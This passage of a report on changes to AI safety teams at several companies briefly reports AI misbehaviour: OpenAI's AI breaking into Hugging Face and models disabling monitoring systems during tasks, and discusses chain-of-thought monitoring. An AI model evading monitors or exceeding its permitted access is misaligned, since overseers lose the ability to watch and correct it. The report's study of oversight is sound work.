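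Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* emphasizes the staff's fears about access, independence and the detection of threats. The group campaigns to protect whistleblowers, so it has reason to take employees' objections seriously. The team had not yet moved when the reports appeared, so nobody could have known whether those fears would come true. A fair test would compare when the team first received each model, which tests it completed and what changes it obtained, before and after September 2026.

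The transfer coincided with a change in DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, according to Daily News. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind while remaining Google's chief AI architect. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he would advise the new leaders and work with Google's chief executive on strategic questions about AGI. The responsibility team therefore had to build relations with a new division while the people they knew in the old one were also changing jobs.

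It is also unclear what will happen to DeepMind's internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates its research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. If King's job moves with the team, one co-chair will answer to global affairs and the other to DeepMind. That could bring in a useful outside perspective, or it could slow the council's decisions. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes expert reviews of every AI launch, along with an evaluation of whether its safeguards are adequate. These formal checks may stay much as they were, but a new manager can still change how hard the reviewers press their objections.

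Daily News, a weak source for this claim, reports that Google's teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind while other safety researchers move. If the report is right, the transfer separates the researchers who test for dangerous knowledge from those who train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the two groups will need to share findings across divisions.

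One rough division of the Glass.ai estimate left only 51 safety staff for Google DeepMind in March 2026, fewer than the 90 this one team had in August. Either Glass.ai missed many of them, or it counted fewer people at other companies than that division implies. A new count of DeepMind's safety staff would be about 90 lower even if no one had left Google, and journalists could easily report that as a cut.

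### Resignations from DeepMind

Resignations by safety researchers around the same time did reduce DeepMind's staff. Josh Engels left the AGI safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bilal Chughtai, who also worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced in mid-September that he had resigned. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* quotes their posts.

They gave reasons that concern the whole industry, and the accounts of their posts don't mention the transfer to global affairs. Chughtai said AI might kill everyone and that companies should slow down and coordinate. Engels worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. He had enjoyed his work at Google and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. At METR he plans to study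 how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

If DeepMind had 30 to 40 technical safety researchers, as the estimates for 2025 suggest, two departures would shrink the group by roughly 5–7% until Google filled the posts, which could be a noticeable loss. The field as a whole lost less than DeepMind did, because Engels now does similar work outside the company and Chughtai said his next job would be to help more people work on catastrophic risks.

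*Why I left Google DeepMind*, a first-person essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's efforts to get DeepMind to keep its commitment against supporting autonomous weapons. Over several months, the author asked many senior people to act, including some known for their concern about AI ethics, and nearly all declined. The essay gives one side of a dispute and does not show how many colleagues agreed. It does describe a limit on what safety staff can do, because a company may employ hundreds of them and still leave decisions about military customers to others.

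### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Its designers, engineers and other specialists helped product teams turn the company's responsible-AI principles into features and warnings. In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised the team and moved most members to other parts of the company, leaving about seven. It laid off the rest in March 2023, during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs. The newsletter Platformer first reported the layoffs.

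The reorganisation came as Microsoft was preparing to put OpenAI's models into its products. In a recording that Platformer obtained, the executive John Montgomery told the team that senior management was pressing very hard to get the newest models to customers quickly. He said the team was evolving rather than disappearing. Former members said that their work had connected general principles to product design, and that nobody would now do it the same way.

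Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it was spending more on responsible AI overall. Its staffing figures give some support to that claim. In May 2023 the company said it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later it reported more than 400, over half of them (more than 200) full time. The figures don't show how many of the additional people were new to the company.

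Both sides of this dispute could be correct. Microsoft seems to have employed more people on responsible AI after it closed the team than before. But staff spread across product groups report to managers with launch dates to meet, while the 30 people in the old team had one another's support when they objected to a feature. Microsoft closed the team through a reassignment and then a layoff, and only the layoff certainly ended jobs.

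Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, and other employees left voluntarily in autumn 2026. The company-wide totals do not show how many of those who left worked on responsible AI.

### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability had fewer than 20 people and was unusually open about the company's faults. Under Rumman Chowdhury, it published research in 2021 on racial and gender bias in the software that cropped users' photographs, and Twitter then let users see whole photographs. It also offered outsiders prizes for finding further bias. Another study from the company found that its recommendation system amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it covered.

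Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 4 November the company laid off about half of its 7,500 employees, including nearly everyone on the ethics team. Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Chowdhury and other critics replied that the company had given up its ability to check its own algorithms.

In March 2023 Twitter published part of the code for its recommendation system, which Musk presented as a gain in transparency. Outsiders could now see some of the rules for ranking posts, but they could not use the code to repeat the study of political bias, because that also required data on what millions of users had seen.

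Of the four companies, Twitter has the clearest record of lost capacity. The best figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, which used its legal power to demand answers from the company. In January 2024 it reported that Twitter, by then called X, had cut its global trust-and-safety staff by 30% since Musk's purchase, and that the number of trust-and-safety engineers had fallen from 279 to 55. That month X also announced a plan to hire 100 content moderators in Texas. Moderators can remove abusive posts, but they cannot replace the engineers who build the systems that find them.

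### Meta's earlier teams and its risk reviewers

Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, according to the Wall Street Journal. The team had about two dozen people, who tried to foresee how new products might harm users and society. Meta said it would continue the work in issue-specific teams and expected most of the members to do similar jobs elsewhere in the company, but it did not guarantee them new posts.

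In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team, whose tasks included checking whether models worked equally well for different groups of people. Most members joined the generative-AI product group, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its core products. Google gave the same reason five months later for moving its responsible-AI teams into DeepMind.

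NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually return an immediate decision with a list of requirements. Previously, human reviewers had to approve product changes before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new and complicated questions. But internal documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. One former executive feared that products would launch faster with less scrutiny, so problems would be discovered only after they had caused harm.

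In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, which had grown after a 2019 privacy settlement with American regulators. Meta said its reviews had matured enough for automated checks to handle routine cases. The cuts are direct evidence of a smaller staff, but their effect on capacity depends on the software. If nine reviews in ten really were routine, the remaining staff could give more time to the others, but nobody will look at an unusual risk that the questionnaire fails to recognise.

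In the same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its AI models. The cuts affected product teams, infrastructure and Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the company's long-established research laboratory, but not the new group building its most advanced models. The division's head, Alexandr Wang, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. As far as anyone has shown, most of the 600 did not have safety jobs, so counting them all as safety layoffs would be misleading. But the cuts to FAIR left Meta with fewer people who had the time and skill to question a model's design.

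### Virtue AI's short stay at Meta

Meta seemed to be rebuilding in June 2026, when it hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up whose tools automatically searched models for weaknesses and limited their behaviour while they ran. Such tools matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can send a message or delete a file before anyone has read its output. The three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were to stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

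According to Axios, as cited in People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. An internal memo called safe and trustworthy systems "foundational" for a company shipping AI to billions of people. The terms of the deal were not public. Meta had used the same method earlier in the year to recruit the team behind Dreamer, a start-up for building AI agents, without buying the whole company.

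On 2 October Meta confirmed that it was letting the Virtue employees go. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, says they left after four months, although the reports of their hiring and departure are only 14 weeks apart. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, attributed the departure to clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

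A clash of work styles could be anything from a disagreement over meetings to a dispute about when tests should delay a release. Only the second would reveal much about Meta's commitment to safety. Gold concludes only that Meta is still working out its approach to AI safety. The exit after 14 weeks suggests poor planning on at least one side, because that is hardly enough time for a team to learn a large company's systems and change its safety protocols.

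By the definitions used here, the exit is closer to a layoff than to a dismissal, since Meta ended the jobs of a whole group and alleged no misconduct. Meta had fewer safety staff in October than in July, but the group's arrival and exit made no difference to the headcount compared with May, before it joined, unless Meta had put off other hiring because of it. The two safety teams that Meta had named to the Future of Life Institute existed before Virtue arrived.

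Other companies may have lost more than Meta did. Virtue had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it lost its leaders when Meta hired Virtue's founders. A failed acquisition of this kind can reduce the supply of independent safety testing even if the buyer's own staff does not shrink.

### Fewer people or different managers

The table separates events that ended jobs from those that mainly changed where people worked. When a company dissolved a team and then laid off the remaining members, it lists the two steps separately.

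| Event | People involved | Kind of change | Effect on the company's headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2020: Timnit Gebru | 1 team leader | Dismissal, or resignation by Google's account | 1 fewer |
| Google, February 2021: Margaret Mitchell | 1 team leader | Dismissal | 1 fewer |
| Google, early 2024: Responsible Innovation | About 30 | New reporting lines | No known job losses |
| Google, April 2024: responsible-AI teams to DeepMind | Not stated | New reporting lines | None announced |
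| Google, August and September 2026: AGI safety researchers | 2 | Resignations | 2 fewer until replaced |
| Google, September 2026: AI responsibility team | About 90 | New reporting lines | None reported |
| Microsoft, October 2022: ethics and society | About 30 at its peak, 7 afterwards | Reassignment | Little or none |
| Microsoft, March 2023: ethics and society | About 7 | Layoff | About 7 fewer |
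| Twitter, November 2022: machine-learning ethics | Fewer than 20 | Layoff | Nearly the whole team |
| Meta, September 2022: Responsible Innovation | About 24 | Team dissolved | Unclear, as new posts were not guaranteed |
| Meta, November 2023: Responsible AI | Not stated | Team dissolved, members reassigned | Little or none |
| Meta, October 2025: risk organisation | More than 100 | Layoff | More than 100 fewer |
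| Meta, October 2026: Virtue AI group | 3 founders and their staff | Closest to a layoff | Back to the level before June |

Meta's layoff of risk reviewers was the largest known job loss in the table, although most of them reviewed ordinary products and did not work on frontier models. Google transferred nearly as many people, 90, with no reported job losses. The transfer could still lead to losses through resignations. If a fifth of the team resigned over the next year and Google did not replace them, the team would lose 18 people, about as many as Twitter laid off in a day, without any company announcement.

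## Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams whose job was to prepare for AI far more capable than its products at the time. It announced no layoffs with the closures and moved most of the remaining members to other work, so it lost leaders and research plans more than staff. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether a fourth team, Preparedness, still exists.

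| OpenAI team | Dates | Known size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Not stated | Both leaders resigned; OpenAI moved the other members to different teams |
| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Not stated | The leader resigned; OpenAI spread the members across the company |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | 6 or 7 | OpenAI reassigned the members; the leader got a new title and later left |
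| Preparedness | Founded October 2023 | Not stated | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |

### Superalignment and the teams that followed

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In December 2023 it published its first results, a method that might help people supervise such systems, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. To stand in for a human supervisor, the researchers used a weak model to label the training examples for a much stronger one. They then measured how far the strong model learned the intended task instead of copying the weak model's mistakes. The strong model did better than the weak one but worse than it would have with correct labels.

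OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added chips. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips at the time and tripled its stock every year, the team's 20,000 would make up only 2.2% of the total after two years. The team seems not to have received even the promised amount. People who knew the team told Fortune in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute, and Leike wrote when he left that his group had struggled to get it.

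In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. It also fired Pavel Izmailov, who had by then moved from the team to work on reasoning. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike took up similar work at Anthropic the same month. VentureBeat reported that the resignations added to public concern about OpenAI's safety practices, and that the company tried to address this concern with a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own directors. A committee of directors can question a release, but it could not replace the team's research because it doesn't run experiments.

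The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the outside world could cope with AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. He said some of his projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had set up a month earlier under Joshua Achiam. According to the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in February 2026, reassigned its six or seven people and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

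The closure of Mission Alignment probably had little effect on model releases, because the team mainly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public and did not test models. It was a bigger problem for long projects. Work that began in AGI Readiness may have been reassigned twice in 16 months, and a serious study of how society should prepare for AGI could easily take longer.

### The merger of safety and research

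Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered alignment, training methods that reward a model for following written rules, and the dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI calls preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head.

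Weeks earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that Heidecke and Glaese headed its two main safety groups. One of them had since left, and the other had a much wider job. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

The merger removed only Heidecke, but it may change how the company settles disagreements. For example, a safety manager might want two more weeks of tests while a research manager wants the same chips for the next training run. If they have different bosses, the dispute may reach the chief executive or the board. If both report to Glaese, she can settle it quickly and probably with a better grasp of the technical details, but people above her may never hear about it.

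### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report for The Next Web, which added OpenAI's reply the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web conceded that it should have asked the company for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

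The Financial Times and OpenAI both described senior people in charge of separate subjects, including biological risk and cyber risk. The Financial Times reported that these people were in existing teams. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called "our head of safety", dropping the word "interim". OpenAI's safety framework tracks those same subjects, so each still seems to have someone in charge. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

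The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. Both sides could be honestly describing the same organisation chart if the subject leaders work in different groups but still meet under the old name. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to say whether anyone below Jain is responsible for Preparedness as a whole, and whether Preparedness has its own staff and compute. It would also help to know who combines the separate findings before they reach the Safety Advisory Group.

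According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion a week earlier. OpenAI therefore seemed to be closing its catastrophic-risk team only weeks after a serious loss of control. But news of the merger of safety and research came out before Hugging Face detected the intrusion. If the Preparedness change was part of the same plan, the breach did not cause it, though OpenAI could still have changed the plan afterwards.

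Achiam and OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, had also left by August, according to the Financial Times report relayed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The former chief operating officer had left too, and the chief revenue officer had just announced that she was leaving. Some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. This wide turnover among senior staff makes it harder to read the safety departures as a judgement on safety in particular.

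### One central team or safety staff in every group

A central team can add up risks that separate owners see only in part. Constantin objects to the new arrangement on this ground, because no single team would have the whole picture. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company will not release a model with more than a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. Three specialists each find a 5% chance in their own subject, so each approves the release. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is:

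1 − 0.95³ = 14%

That is over the limit, but none of the three had the job of working it out. Risks can also make each other worse. A model without enough biological knowledge to design a pathogen may be able to break into a laboratory's network and steal the instructions.

A central team can also keep its standards consistent. If the biology specialist flags any model that gives a beginner any help at all, while the cyber specialist flags only models that can complete a whole attack, executives cannot compare their results. The head of a central team also has a clear duty to say when a release should wait, whereas three separate specialists may each expect one of the others to say it.

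The case for embedding safety staff in product and research groups rests partly on access to compute. The Superalignment team had eminent leaders and a public promise of compute, but it still depended on managers elsewhere to provide the chips. A safety researcher in the group training a model can use that group's compute, hear early about changes to the model (the advantage that Google's testers feared losing), and often fix a fault instead of writing a report about it. A separate team that receives only the finished model may have to recommend discarding a billion-dollar training run, and few executives would agree to that.

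Product groups also make too many small decisions for a central team to review. For example, the designer of a coding agent must choose which commands it may run without asking the user. A safety specialist in the same group can help with that choice in an afternoon.

The main danger of embedding is that the specialist's manager has a launch date to meet and also decides the specialist's pay. A company can avoid some of this danger by having specialists report to someone outside the team they work in. Many banks place risk officers in their trading departments but have them report to a chief risk officer, not to the head of trading. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which its Preparedness leaders all report to Jain. But under Chen's memo, Jain's teams report to Glaese, who also manages research. The nearest equivalent at a bank would be a chief risk officer who reported to someone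 in charge of both risk and trading.

Embedding specialists in other teams seems better for finding and fixing problems early, while a central team seems better for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI is large enough to do both. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI kept the specialists but gave up the team that combined their findings, and the loss of that team would matter most just before a release.

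### Why three safety researchers were arguing about scratchpads

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who was on its safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment. If the company had about 60 technical safety researchers, which is only a guess, it lost about 5% of them.

All three had been concerned with how much of a model's reasoning people can follow. Since late 2024 OpenAI has sold reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and may spot a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. A different design could let a model do more of its reasoning as numbers that nobody can read. Such a model might be more capable, but a monitor would have much less reasoning to check.

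Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on preserving this kind of monitoring, with Wang and senior people from several developers among the co-authors. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

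Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let METR, the evaluation nonprofit, investigate the breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The scope of METR's inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Any company would protect its designs, but because research and safety were under one executive, the person protecting them was also responsible for the safety work that the inquiry was meant to help.

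### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 pm meetings and fired them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends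 firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal broke the story the next day. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* relates. None of the three received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. What they say OpenAI told them differs from person to person:

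| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and shared no secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

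On 8 October, the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also said their abrupt dismissal had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety.

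OpenAI's research leaders wrote the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed that developers should keep their models monitorable. They didn't specify the breach in their statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

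Some of OpenAI's later comments made its reasons less clear. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, which seems to rule out the only reason Wang says she was given.

### What remains unknown about the dismissals

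Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the evidence. The company has not said which information the researchers allegedly mishandled or who received it. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. It is also unclear whether OpenAI dismissed any of the other people it questioned and, if not, why it dismissed only these three.

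Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the reasons were weak and probably a pretext, though he calls the real motive unclear. He points out that the reasons differed for each person even though the meetings took place at the same time. This doesn't prove much, because an honest investigation can find different faults in different people, and a company that dismisses three colleagues may want to tell them all before they can warn each other. The lack of a written explanation is a better reason for suspicion, because it leaves the researchers unable to answer the charge.

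The deleted messages don't settle the matter either. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroyed a record that might have cleared him.

Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni first wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. He later said that part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. Their warning may have been sound regardless of why OpenAI fired them. According to The Hans India, OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task.

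A similar dispute followed Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Safety researchers often need to talk to outsiders, so strict secrecy rules will affect them more often than most employees, even if OpenAI applies the rules evenly. The two episodes therefore do not prove that OpenAI is hostile to safety researchers, but they may affect other safety staff in much the same way as hostility would.

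Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public. He also feared that OpenAI would drop METR, but in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

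If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to other people. But the terms may not reassure an employee who wants to complain about a manager in confidence, because the company would have to know. A written rule on what safety staff may tell assessors, and through which channels, would help both sides, and Korbak has asked for one.

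### Resignations and reassignments at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research on why models flatter their users. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had often seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular commitment. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Their reasons had little in common, although news reports such as *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated the two exits as a single wave.

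When Sharma left, Anthropic lost the leader of a team that works directly on its defences against misuse. His letter was mostly about his own values and the state of the world, so it contains little about the team's size or resources.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention, although he worked on building models and was not safety staff by the definition used here. He had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI can do.

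He gave up unvested Anthropic shares, which suggests that his warning was sincere but isn't evidence that it was right. He kept his stake in OpenAI and joked at Stanford University in November that he liked money, then promised to give the value of his shares to AI safety organisations.

The response inside Anthropic is better evidence about its safety work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so few people are better placed to know. His reply also suggests that Anthropic's safety staff, at least senior ones, can criticise the company in public.

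Anthropic has also reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Few people in these three fields study whether a model deceives the people who test it. Most reliability engineers, for example, keep a service running and fix crashes. Adding all 150 to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March 2026 would therefore overstate the company's safety staff, at 269.

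The engineers could still help the safety researchers indirectly by building what a safety team needs, such as secure places to run dangerous tests and systems that reliably record what agents have done. If they returned to product work after three months, they would leave behind useful tools but no lasting increase in staff.

The latest published count of Anthropic's safety staff is from March, so how much the group grew during the rest of 2026 is unknown. The company's total staff grew very quickly, and some of the new employees probably work on safety. A company can also give its existing staff more time, as Anthropic did on 30 November when it delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

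### A very small team at xAI

xAI's safety team consisted of only two or three people for most of 2025, two people told the newspaper for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. This is the best available source for a figure that others have repeated without saying where it came from. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. In a team of three, one resignation removes a third of the staff.

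Safety teams at Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, The Washington Post reports. Users later made such images with Grok on a large scale. More safety staff would not have helped much if managers were ignoring these warnings.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company punished him for similar warnings. In a 2026 lawsuit, he claims that he repeatedly told his supervisors xAI was neglecting safety and that it fired him in September 2025, before he could present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The lawsuit gives only his side. Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

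Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and its most senior person responsible for safety, left in February 2026. He had led both research and safety, the same combination that Glaese took on at OpenAI five months later. Another co-founder and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Ba's farewell, in which he thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team, did not suggest a dispute over safety.

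Musk then published a new organisation chart with no safety team on it, as The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* points out. One former employee said safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Another said there was no safety work at all and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeat these interviews, so all three articles depend on the same anonymous sources. Musk said he had let some people go in a reorganisation to make the company faster. The former employees also complained that xAI was always trying to catch up with its rivals.

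xAI's chart showed no safety team, and neither former employee described the safety specialists it would have needed to spread the work across its product groups instead. By mid-March nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left, according to Fortune (2026), and he wrote that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". That gave him an opportunity to create a proper safety team, but in early June the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of one.

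## Whether competition or concentration weakens safety work

Former employees of xAI complained that the company neglected safety and that it was always trying to catch up with its rivals. The two complaints may be connected, since a developer with strong rivals may cut precautions because they take time. But a lack of rivals could also weaken safety work, because a developer's customers, staff and regulators would have nowhere else to turn. Both effects could occur at once in a market where a few firms keep overtaking one another.

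Competition probably puts more pressure on time and compute than on salaries. If each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic cost $5 million a year, an invented and generous figure, they would cost about $600 million a year, or 3.5% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. A month of extra testing is harder to justify when a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

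### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this pressure as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

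| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI succeeds | 1 |
| Another team's AI succeeds | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. It succeeds in 90% of the races it wins, so its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Both teams therefore have a reason to reduce safety slightly.

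The teams stop cutting safety at s = 0.5. If one team went down to 0.4 while the other stayed at 0.5, it would again win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been with total safety, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

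With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is:

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams and more enmity between them both reduce safety. A larger µ increases safety, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when skill decides the race.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

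| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
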